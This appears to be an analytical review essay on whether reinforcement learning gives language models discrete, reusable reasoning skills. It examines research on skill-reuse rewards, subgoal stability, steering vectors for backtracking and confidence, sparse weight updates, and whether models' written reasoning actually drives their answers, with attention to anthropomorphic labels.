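*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* gives an explicit theory of discrete units, in which a problem determines a hierarchy of hidden choices that produce the written solution. Each choice picks one module from a finite list. Some modules are skills, which are local operations such as substituting an expression into an equation. Others are routing mechanisms that determine which earlier result the next operation uses.

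By the main theorem, the distribution of written solutions is enough, under certain conditions, to recover the hidden choices apart from their names. One condition is that solutions vary enough to tell neighbouring modules apart. If "translate the problem into a system of equations" always came just before "isolate a variable and substitute", the two steps could be a single routine. Solutions that set up the same equations but then subtract one equation from the other show that the first step is separate.

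The theorem assumes that the hidden choices are discrete and that each has a distinct effect on the text. It therefore describes when someone could identify the units if they exist, but it doesn't show that a language model has any.

A further result concerns outcome rewards. Take any event in a solution, such as a substitution at a certain point. Let q be its probability before training, s the overall success rate, and Δ the difference in success rate between solutions with the event and solutions without it. Among successful solutions, the event is more common than before by

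q(1 − q)Δ / s

For example, suppose the event occurs in 20% of solutions, and the success rate is 50% with it and 10% without it. The overall success rate is then 18%, and the event occurs in 56% of successful solutions.

The paper interprets this increase as showing that reinforcement learning divides solutions into modules. But the formula applies equally to half a module, to two modules that always occur together, or to a habit of writing longer answers. Outcome rewards reinforce any behaviour that correlates with success, whether or not it is a reusable unit.

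The experiments provide better evidence. The researchers used 24 string functions from Yuan and colleagues and added ten routing rules, such as joining two earlier results before applying the next function. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct only on chains of three functions, first with supervised training and then with outcome rewards. They report that reinforcement learning improved accuracy on single functions by 43.7%, although neither training stage included single functions. The model could therefore use a function outside the chains it had practised, which meets the reuse requirement fairly well.

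The experiments provide less evidence about the other requirements. The prompts name each function, so the experimenters had already marked the boundaries. In another run, they left eight functions out of the reinforcement learning data, and accuracy fell on chains that used them. Because they tested only chains with the missing functions, the result doesn't show whether the other functions were unaffected.

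#### What the labels build in

The researchers also looked for reusable skills in ordinary mathematics. They collected solutions to 643 problems from each of two released models, treating Qwen3-4B as a supervised model and Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 as a reinforcement-learning model. Another language model read the solutions, listed basic mathematical skills and numbered them. It then converted each solution into a sequence of these numbers.

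The reinforcement-learning model produced substantially more distinct sequences of two and three skills than the supervised model, and about as many distinct longer sequences. The supervised model used longer sequences relatively more often, which the researchers take as a sign that it follows fixed templates. They interpret the variety of short sequences as a sign that the reinforcement-learning model flexibly recombines reusable modules.

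This method can't test whether the units are discrete, because it turns every solution into a sequence of whole numbers, even one in which the reasoning changes gradually. A language model told to list basic skills will list some whether or not the skills are discrete. Testing the boundaries would require a second model to divide the same solutions independently, or the first model to divide them again using a shorter list.

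Longer solutions could also account for some of the variety. Suppose two models choose at random among 50 skills, and one writes ten steps per solution while the other writes 30. Over 643 solutions, the first would produce about 5,000 distinct sequences of three skills and the second almost 17,000, although neither is more flexible. But length is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since it would also have increased the variety of longer sequences. The two released models may also differ in ways other than reinforcement learning.

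Even if the result is right, it doesn't fit well with the idea of skills as correlated actions. If each labelled step has more possible neighbours, it probably predicts the next step less well. Any strong correlations would then have to be within the labelled steps, which this count doesn't measure.

### A reward for reusing sequences

Xu, Feng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Skill Reuse as Compression in Agentic RL* that rewarding only success permits one-off solutions, which work on the training tasks but transfer poorly. If so, we can't assume that outcome rewards produce reusable units, which counts against the usual skill explanation. Their method, ReuseRL, therefore rewards reuse directly.

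They trained agents that act in text environments. Simple rules translate each action into a skill from a small alphabet. ALFWorld, a simulated household, has five skills. Moving around counts as Explore if the agent is carrying nothing and as Transport if it is carrying something. In one task, the agent has to put a clean ladle on a countertop. It goes to a drawer, opens it, takes the ladle, goes to the sink, cleans the ladle, goes to the countertop and puts the ladle down. The seven actions become

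Explore, Explore, Take, Transport, Transform, Transport, Deliver

ReuseRL then builds a dictionary from successful episodes. The dictionary starts with the single skills and adds phrases of up to four skills by joining neighbours that often occur together. ReuseRL keeps a new phrase only if doing so reduces the total bits needed to store the dictionary and encode the episodes with it.

Suppose the dictionary has gained the phrases "Explore, Take", "Transport, Transform" and "Transport, Deliver". The ladle episode then needs only four entries:

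Explore | Explore, Take | Transport, Transform | Transport, Deliver

With the five single skills alone, each step takes log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits, so the episode takes 16.3 bits. Adding three phrases brings the dictionary to eight entries, and the episode can then be encoded as four entries of 3 bits each, or 12 bits in total. Storing the three phrases takes 19.9 bits, so adding them reduces the total number of bits once five successful episodes have this form.

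The segmentation cost is the smallest number of dictionary entries that covers the episode, divided by the maximum number of steps. In ALFWorld the maximum is 50, so the ladle episode costs 4/50 = 0.08. The agent earns 10 for success minus ten times this cost, which comes to 9.2. An agent that took the ladle straight away but wandered while carrying it might also need seven steps:

Take | Transport | Transport, Transform | Transport | Transport, Deliver

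This episode needs five entries and earns 9.0. A plain penalty on length would give both episodes 8.6.

Xu and colleagues compared ReuseRL with GRPO and with GRPO plus a length penalty, using models with 1.5 to 1.7 billion parameters. The table gives success rates on test tasks. In this version of Countdown, the agent makes one calculation at a time and can undo it.

| Test tasks | GRPO | GRPO with length penalty | ReuseRL |
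|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, similar to training | 84.3% | 96.4% | 97.1% |
| ALFWorld, different from training | 79.9% | 91.8% | 93.3% |
| Cooking game | 75.0% | 64.0% | 81.7% |
| Countdown | 68.5% | 77.0% | 80.4% |

In ALFWorld and Countdown, most of ReuseRL's gain over GRPO came from shorter episodes. Agents trained with ReuseRL solved only one more ALFWorld scene than agents trained with the length penalty on the similar tasks, and two more on the different ones. The cooking game provides the clearest evidence for rewarding reuse. Agents trained with the length penalty often cooked ingredients that were already cooked, and burned food accounted for 74% of their failures, compared with 3% under ReuseRL.

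To test whether the choice of skills mattered, Xu and colleagues assigned the Countdown actions to skills at random. The success rate was 75.2%, better than with GRPO but worse than with the length penalty. A sensible choice of skills therefore helps training, but this doesn't establish that the agents' behaviour already came in those units. With the original skills, the advantage over the length penalty on Countdown also shrank with model size, from 3.4 points at 1.5 billion parameters to 1.0 at 7 billion. Xu and colleagues suggest that larger models learn some reusable structure from success rewards alone.

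The phrases in ReuseRL's dictionary depended on which successes the method examined. When it built the dictionary only from the current batch of successes, the Countdown result fell to 68.9%, about the same as GRPO. ReuseRL did much better on Countdown with a store of 256 recent successes. In the cooking game, however, the store slightly lowered the success rate, because common patterns from simple recipes displaced those that hard recipes needed.

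Evidence for the premise about one-off solutions is mostly indirect. In successful ALFWorld episodes, agents trained with GRPO averaged 15.3 steps, and 40% of their actions were repeats. Agents trained with ReuseRL averaged 9.3 steps, and 14% of their actions were repeats. Outcome rewards had left much wasted behaviour, but the length penalty removed it just as well without rewarding reuse. A more direct test would train a model with GRPO alone and measure how well one fixed dictionary compresses its successful episodes on both easy and hard tasks.

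Xu and colleagues also prove that a dictionary that compresses a large sample of successes well should compress further successes by the same policy about as well. The result doesn't cover new kinds of task or a policy that changes during training.

### Subgoals that last one turn

Some language agents write out their units of behaviour explicitly. An agent trained with HiPER, a recent method, decides at every turn whether to keep its current subgoal or write a new one, and then chooses an action. For example, the subgoal "heat the object" should cover going to an appliance, opening it, putting the object inside and turning it on. Such a subgoal works like an option whose stopping rule the agent has to learn.

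Mohajer Hamidi, Cheng and colleagues (2026) warn in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Stable Temporal Abstraction for Language Model Agents* that an agent may replace its subgoal almost every turn. They measured this in agents based on Qwen3-0.6B. By the end of training, on 55% of all turns in ALFWorld and 60% in WebShop (a simulated online shop), the agents dropped a subgoal that had lasted only one turn. The output format marked explicit boundaries between subgoals, but training didn't make those boundaries stable.

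The researchers then added a small penalty for replacing a subgoal after one turn and another for keeping one that had already lasted eight turns. Early replacements fell to 7% of turns in ALFWorld and 15% in WebShop, and subgoals lasted an average of 4.0 and 2.9 turns, respectively. At each run's best checkpoint, success rose from 83.3% to 91.4% in ALFWorld and from 61.4% to 69.3% in WebShop. The size of the gain is uncertain because there were only three runs per setting, and its 95% confidence interval in ALFWorld runs from 0.2 to 16 points.

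Quadrupling the penalty reduced early replacements in ALFWorld to 2%, but success fell to 87.5%. Longer-lasting subgoals may help the agent up to a point, but the researchers had to choose the durations and the penalty themselves.

A new subgoal also doesn't always mean new behaviour. An agent could reword "find a mug" as "look for a mug" and continue the same search. The experiment therefore shows that the agents' stated subgoals were unstable, but their actions could still have followed longer routines. It is evidence against treating an agent's stated subgoals as a record of its skills.

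### Backtracking and confidence inside the model

Researchers can also look for units in a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. A steering vector is a direction in these activations. Researchers often find one by subtracting the average activations without a behaviour from the average activations with it. If adding the vector makes the behaviour more common and subtracting it makes it rarer, the direction has some control over the behaviour.

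*Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) reports that steering vectors could adjust three behaviours (backtracking, expressing uncertainty and testing examples) in two DeepSeek-R1-Distill models on 50 new tasks. But the behaviours are separable only if the vector for each one also leaves the others unchanged. The models had also learned from another model's solutions, so their behaviours didn't necessarily come from outcome rewards.

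A backtracking direction can exist before a model learns to reason at length. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) describes a direction from a base model, trained only to predict text, that triggered backtracking in the version fine-tuned for reasoning. The direction did more than raise the probability of words associated with backtracking. It seems to represent something that leads to backtracking but may be more general than a backtracking skill.

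Confidence is one candidate. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues, 2026) examines points where a model proposes an answer and then either stops or keeps checking. In three 32-billion-parameter models, 84% to 89% of responses contained only one distinct answer, but the models typically proposed it five to nine times.

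The researchers had the model rate its confidence from 0 to 9 at each proposal and computed a confidence direction from the difference between high and low ratings. They also computed a commitment direction from the difference between final proposals and earlier ones, which the models often followed with a word such as "Wait". The table gives the difference between steering each direction one way and the other, in percentage points for backtracking and in points on the rating scale for confidence.

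| Model | Backtracking, commitment direction | Backtracking, confidence direction | Confidence, commitment direction | Confidence, confidence direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | 56 | 59 | 1.1 | 4.7 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 64 | 65 | 1.2 | 4.3 |
| Distill 32B | 81 | 74 | 0.6 | 6.1 |

Backtracking and stated confidence are only partly separable. The commitment direction changed how likely the model was to backtrack with little effect on its stated confidence, but the confidence direction changed both, and it changed backtracking about as much as the commitment direction did.

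Stronger steering generally had a larger effect on backtracking. When Cheng and colleagues kept steering after an early proposal, they could reduce the number of later proposals by about four or increase it by almost five, with little effect on accuracy. We would expect this if backtracking depends on a graded sense of confidence. But a model's tendency to backtrack could also vary by degrees even if the model follows a fixed routine once it starts. The experiment measured how often the models continued and for how long, which doesn't distinguish these possibilities.

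### Categories of reasoning in base models

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, used an algorithm to find behaviours rather than choosing them in advance. They averaged a model's activations over each sentence of its reasoning and trained a sparse autoencoder on the averages. This network describes each input with a few features from a learned list. A language model then named the features by reading sentences that activated them strongly.

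The features depended little on chance. When the researchers trained the autoencoder for one model five times from different random starting points, an average of 93.3% of the features matched between runs. Earlier work had found a rate of about 30% for large autoencoders.

However, repeatable features don't have to be discrete units. In a long, narrow cloud of points, repeated analyses can easily find the longest direction, even though the points don't form separate groups. The researchers also limited the number of features in advance to between five and 50, and their score favoured lists whose categories a language model judged distinct. The score rose as the lists grew and began to level off at around 10 to 20 categories. For individual models, they chose lists of five to 15 categories. These results are better evidence for a useful level of detail than for a single correct number of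 skills.

The researchers next tested whether base models already had the behaviours. For each category, they trained a vector to push the base model towards the reasoning model's next token. The base model then generated the solution. Wherever the two models predicted different next tokens, the reasoning model's activations determined which vector to add.

This closed on average about 76% of the gap between the base model and the reasoning model on three mathematics benchmarks, for four models trained with reinforcement learning. In the largest of these, accuracy rose from 69.5% to 95.5% on grade-school problems, where the reasoning model scored 97.2%, and from 61.1% to 81.8% on harder problems, where the reasoning model scored 95.8%. The average was only 11% for four models that had instead learned from a stronger model's solutions.

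Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use behaviours it already has. Kobayashi and colleagues found something similar in their movement agents, which could reach every location but rarely tried new sequences. If the conclusion holds more widely, the units come largely from pretraining, and the model learns from outcome rewards how to choose between them.

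The vectors for different categories are not interchangeable. In two of the models, the full method closed about 77% of the gap, but a control that added the vector for a random category closed only 20% to 28%. With five to 15 categories, a random choice is right 7% to 20% of the time, which may account for part of the control's gain. The rest could mean that the vectors have overlapping effects.

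This experiment relies heavily on the reasoning model, which runs throughout, selects where to steer and which vector to use, and supplied the tokens used to train the vectors. A stricter test of separability would add one vector at a time and measure every other category of behaviour.

### Changes spread across the weights

If each new skill had its own place in the network, training might change a few compact groups of weights. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues compared released models before and after reinforcement learning and found that 68.5% to 96% of the weights stayed the same (*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, 2025). In the supervised stages they examined, only 6% to 15% stayed the same.

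However, the changed weights were spread across the model rather than grouped compactly, and nearly every layer and weight matrix contained a similar share of them. Although the updates were sparse, their rank, which is the number of independent directions in which a matrix changes, was more than 99% of the maximum.

The researchers then repeated the training, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. The new models performed at least as well as the originals, and more than 90% of their weights matched. Training these weights alone is therefore enough to produce the overall improvement, but the experiment doesn't separate them by skill.

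Runs with different random seeds changed many of the same weights, with about 60% overlap, against 37% expected by chance. The overlap was also higher than chance when the training data differed. If each skill had its own weights, we might expect different data to change different weights. The overlap therefore suggests that skills share weights, although it could also arise because different data can teach some of the same skills.

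The exact share of unchanged weights may be misleading. Mukherjee and colleagues count two values as equal if they differ by no more than 0.00001, and the models store their weights in a 16-bit format. Near 0.01, neighbouring values in this format are about 0.00006 apart, so some weights that seem unchanged may have received updates too small for the format to record.

Scattered changes to a model's weights don't rule out separable behaviour. Venhoff and colleagues cite work by Ward and colleagues in which adapters with rank-one changes, the simplest kind, recovered 73% to 90% of reasoning performance. A small number of directions can therefore produce much of the improvement, even if ordinary training spreads its changes far more widely. To test whether those changes contain separate skills, researchers would have to reverse the ones linked to a single skill and check whether the model kept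 its other skills.

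## Describing learned behaviour in human terms

Even if a model's behaviour comes in separate units, someone still has to name them. Prakash and Buvanesh gave "exploring all branches one by one" as their star-graph example, and themselves called it anthropomorphized. The phrase is easy to understand because a person might solve the puzzle that way. But a reader who sees "Let me try the next branch" in a model's reasoning may also assume that the model does other things a person would do, such as keeping track of the branches already tried. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) calls this linguistic pareidolia, which means seeing a human-like mind in text that resembles what human thought produces but isn't enough evidence of such a mind.

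The problem is much older than language models. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticized programmers who gave parts of their programs names like UNDERSTAND. According to a passage quoted in the blog post *wishful mnemonics* (2023), he advised them to use a meaningless name such as G0034 and see if they could still convince anyone that the program did what the old name implied.

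The same test works for star graphs. If we call the model's pattern G0034 instead of "exploring systematically", we have to say what it consists of. The model writes edges from the centre to the tip of a branch, then starts again from the centre with a branch it hasn't used. This description sounds less impressive, but a program can check every part of it.

### Three claims in one phrase

Someone who writes that a model explores all branches one by one could be making any of these claims:

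- The model's text looks like a search of this kind.
- Writing out the search helps the model reach the right answer.
- The model has a general ability to search exhaustively, which it would also use on other tasks.

A program could test whether the model's written reasoning resembles the search by checking, on many graphs, that every edge mentioned is in the list, that no branch comes up twice and that the model continues until it finds the destination. Phrases such as "next branch" wouldn't be enough evidence on their own.

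Researchers could test whether the written search contributes to the answer by stopping the model partway and making it answer immediately. Suppose it has ruled out three of ten branches and hasn't yet reached the destination. If it relies on the written search, it should pick the right branch about one time in seven. Once it has reached the destination, it should do so almost every time. If it picks the right branch much more often than one time in seven before reaching the destination, it must have found it some other way, perhaps by working back from the destination.

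Saying that a model has learned a general ability requires evidence from other tasks. Researchers could test the model on trees whose branches split again, or in a text game where an object may be in any of ten drawers. If the ability is general, the model should skip and repeat fewer places than it did before training. If it improves only on star graphs, a narrower name for what it learned would be more accurate.

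### Four behaviours and two models

The best case for describing learned behaviour in human terms comes from Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*. They trained Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on Countdown with the same outcome-based reinforcement learning. Both models started with similarly low scores, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama only about 30%.

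To explain the difference, they looked for four behaviours that people also use to solve problems:

- Verification is checking a result against what the problem requires.
- Backtracking is giving up an approach after finding an error and trying another.
- Subgoal setting is choosing an intermediate step to aim for.
- Backward chaining is working back from the target, for example by noting that a target of 75 could come from a number divisible by 5.

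Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, labelled these behaviours in the models' text. Before training, Qwen showed all four more often than Llama, and more often than even a Llama model with 70 billion parameters.

This is only a correlation, so Gandhi and colleagues also changed the starting models. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned Llama on example solutions showing chosen behaviours, a step they call priming. After priming with examples that included backtracking, Llama matched or exceeded Qwen. When the examples instead contained no reasoning, or placeholder text of the same length, Llama reached only 30–35%, so extra length alone didn't produce the gain.

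In another version, every example displayed the behaviours but ended in a wrong answer. Llama did just as well after priming with these examples as it did after priming with correct solutions. Gandhi and colleagues conclude that the behaviours matter more than correct answers. However, a wrong solution can contain many correct steps. If it includes 8 × 35 = 280, a statement that this is too high and then another attempt, it contains a correct check even if it never reaches the target. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the content of the checks is irrelevant.

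Another limitation of the placeholder control is that it removed the arithmetic along with the behaviours, so it can't separate their effects. Gandhi and colleagues handled this better in a later experiment. They trained Llama on two sets of mathematical documents, one rich in the four behaviours and one with hardly any, in the same format and with 8.3 million tokens each. After reinforcement learning, only the Llama trained on the behaviour-rich set matched Qwen.

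These experiments support the claim that the labelled patterns help, at least in that a model which starts with them gains more from training on Countdown. The evidence for the individual labels is weaker. All five behaviour sets included backtracking, so the priming experiments can't show what the other three behaviours would do without it. When the examples contained all four behaviours, reinforcement learning strengthened backtracking and verification but reduced the other two. The study also doesn't establish a general ability to backtrack, because the outcome it measured was success on Countdown.

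People can also fail to apply a label to behaviour that it fits. Early in training, Qwen wrote comments such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later it tried one expression after another until it found a correct one, without commenting on any of them. Anyone counting the words associated with checking would conclude that it had stopped checking, but Gandhi and colleagues believe it was still doing so implicitly.

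### Models trained on irrelevant reasoning

If a model succeeds because it follows the reasoning it writes, then training it to write irrelevant reasoning should hurt its performance. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested this on 30 × 30 mazes. They trained small transformers from scratch to write out a search and then a path to the goal. The training searches came from A*, a standard algorithm that explores the most promising squares first. For some of the models, they swapped the searches between mazes, so each maze came with its own correct path but another maze's search.

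The table gives the share of mazes for which each model found a valid path.

| Training mazes | Test mazes | Trained on paths only | Trained on correct searches | Trained on swapped searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | Without loops | 10.0% | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| Without loops | Caves | 0.1% | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| Random walls | Random walls | not reported | 56.2% | 89.1% |
| Random walls | Caves | not reported | 62.1% | 95.4% |

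The models trained on swapped searches never wrote a valid search of the maze they were given. Their text looked like A* but was about the wrong maze, yet they solved more mazes than the models trained on correct searches. Writing the text clearly helped, since the model trained on paths alone did badly. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that consistency matters more than meaning, because accuracy dipped when they mixed correct and swapped searches.

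Reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of the model trained on correct searches of random-wall mazes from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its searches that were valid fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. A single wrong entry makes a search invalid, so the model may still have been searching but making more mistakes. Even so, a correct path was poor evidence that the search before it was correct.

A later study, *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026), sets an important limit on the result. The researchers trained small models on word problems with up to 15 operations and tested them on longer ones. The problems came from a generator that records which quantities each answer depends on, so a program can check every step. Some models learned from correct reasoning, some from reasoning swapped between problems, and some from correct reasoning with part of its tokens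 shuffled.

| Reasoning in the training data | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| 10% shuffled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| 30% shuffled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| Swapped | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |

The average of 81.7% for swapped reasoning comes mostly from short problems. Accuracy had fallen to 19.9% at 15 operations, and on longer problems it was close to the 15% a model would get by always answering 0. Relevant reasoning therefore mattered most on the longer problems, where easy-to-hard transfer has to happen. This agrees with the proof by Ran-Milo and colleagues that a transformer needs intermediate steps to follow long chains.

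The mazes may have been different from the word problems because the answer to a maze is a long path rather than a single number, which leaves the model room to work step by step after the irrelevant search. The test mazes also changed the layout but not the size of the grid.

Relevant reasoning doesn't have to be correct in every detail, though. The model trained on 10% shuffled reasoning did as well as the model trained on correct reasoning, although none of its reasoning passed the checks. Even for the model trained on correct reasoning, 31.6% of the solutions that reached the right answer on problems with 23 operations contained an invalid step. Luck explains only part of this, because these figures imply that at least 30% of its invalid solutions ended in the right answer, about twice the rate for always answering 0.

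In both studies, the models first learned by imitating reasoning that the experimenters had chosen. Training a model with outcome rewards on its own rollouts does not push it to write irrelevant text, so these results show what is possible but don't establish what usually happens.

### Cutting the reasoning short

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, examined models trained with outcome rewards directly. They cut off the reasoning after each token and measured how likely the model then was to give its eventual answer. Their score is

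CIR = (1/T) Σ JS(pₖ, p_T)

where T is the number of reasoning tokens, pₖ is the probability of the eventual answer after k of them, and p_T is its probability after all of them. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. If the model is already settled on its answer at the beginning, the score is close to 0. If it needs nearly all its reasoning to get there, the score is high.

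Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 40 kinds of puzzle. Its score fell on 19 of them during training and ended below 0.1 on 18. It rose on others, including Countdown, which makes it more plausible that the behaviours Gandhi and colleagues labelled improve performance on that puzzle.

They then trained the model to answer without any reasoning. On puzzles where the reasoning had mattered little and was too vague for another model to recover the answer from it, direct answers were about five percentage points more accurate on average. On puzzles where the reasoning scored well on at least one of these counts, answers with reasoning were 18 points more accurate. So the same model, trained the same way, can depend on its written steps in one task and write them without depending on them in another.

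This test applies to the reasoning as a whole, so a high score doesn't show which part of it matters. A model may need its search but gain nothing from the check that follows. *AhaPro* (2026) cites recent findings that some steps that appear to verify or revise an answer have little effect on it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) measures each step's effect as the change in the model's chance of ending with the correct answer. It reports that when a model answers wrongly, the wrong answer was rarely inevitable from the start.

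Researchers can also add text to a model's reasoning. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes a test that inserts a hint into the reasoning of three models, with 100 responses per question in each condition. If the answers change, the reasoning has some influence on them. For star graphs, the inserted text could place the destination at the end of the wrong branch.

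### The argument over the words

In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues argue that researchers should stop using terms such as "thinking" for the text a model writes before its answer. They cite the work by Gandhi and colleagues as one example of this usage. Models learn from human writing, so their text would contain "wait" and "aha" even if these words played no part in solving the problem. When a person says "aha", something has changed in their mind, but according to Kambhampati and colleagues, a model that writes "aha" differs at the next step only in having one more token in its context.

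The word "aha" proves nothing by itself. But a model also computes internal activations from the text, and the steering experiments suggest that some of these represent confidence and affect backtracking. A change in these activations could cause the model to write "aha", but only an experiment can show whether it does.

Their practical objection is harder to dismiss. They cite their own experiment, in which people who couldn't check a model's answers independently trusted both right and wrong answers more when shown the model's reasoning or a summary of it. A familiar label such as "checking" could well have the same effect on readers of a research paper.

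In arithmetic, carrying makes a sum harder for people, though less so in some formats. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) reports that the length of models' reasoning follows a similar pattern, more closely in larger models. The paper uses this match to argue against the view that the reasoning is only scaffolding, text that helps the model continue without representing how it reaches the answer. Scaffolding alone wouldn't obviously produce such a detailed match, although the paper accepts that this doesn't settle whether the reasoning is faithful. Valmeekam and colleagues found that the length of a model's search correlated strongly with the length of the A* search on familiar mazes (rank correlation 0.98), but hardly at all on unfamiliar ones (0.02). Length may therefore reflect difficulty only on problems like those in training.

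The two sides disagree less than the titles suggest. Kambhampati and colleagues object to treating the text as an explanation for users, and they explicitly exclude research on how it helps the model from this objection. Gandhi and colleagues mostly did that kind of research, although they used human names for what they found.

### Treating a label as a hypothesis

Human names, unlike G0034, help researchers decide what to test. If a pattern is backtracking, preventing it should hurt performance most on problems where the first attempt usually fails. On a star graph, for example, preventing backtracking should do more harm with ten branches than with two. A label that leads to predictions like this is a reasonable hypothesis, and researchers can test it by changing the model's reasoning and by giving the model new tasks.

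*The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) counts a change of strategy as an "Aha!" moment only if it improves performance. This is stricter than counting uses of the word "aha", but an improvement after a change of strategy doesn't prove that the change caused it.

The evidence also determines how strongly a writer can state the claim. A writer who has only the model's text can report that the model lists the branches in turn, and in what share of its responses. If cutting or editing the search changes the answer as predicted, the writer can add that the model uses the search to choose a branch. The writer can say that the model "has learned to explore systematically" only if it also succeeds on other search tasks, which the writer should name. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) points out that "reasoning" can technically mean no more than producing text before an answer,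 so a writer who means only that should say so.

For the star graphs, the evidence doesn't yet justify even the first of these statements. Prakash and Buvanesh's main text describes what the model wrote after training on the two mixtures that failed, but not after training on the one that worked. A writer can say that training on graphs with five branches enabled the model to solve many graphs with ten, and that searching the branches one by one would explain this.
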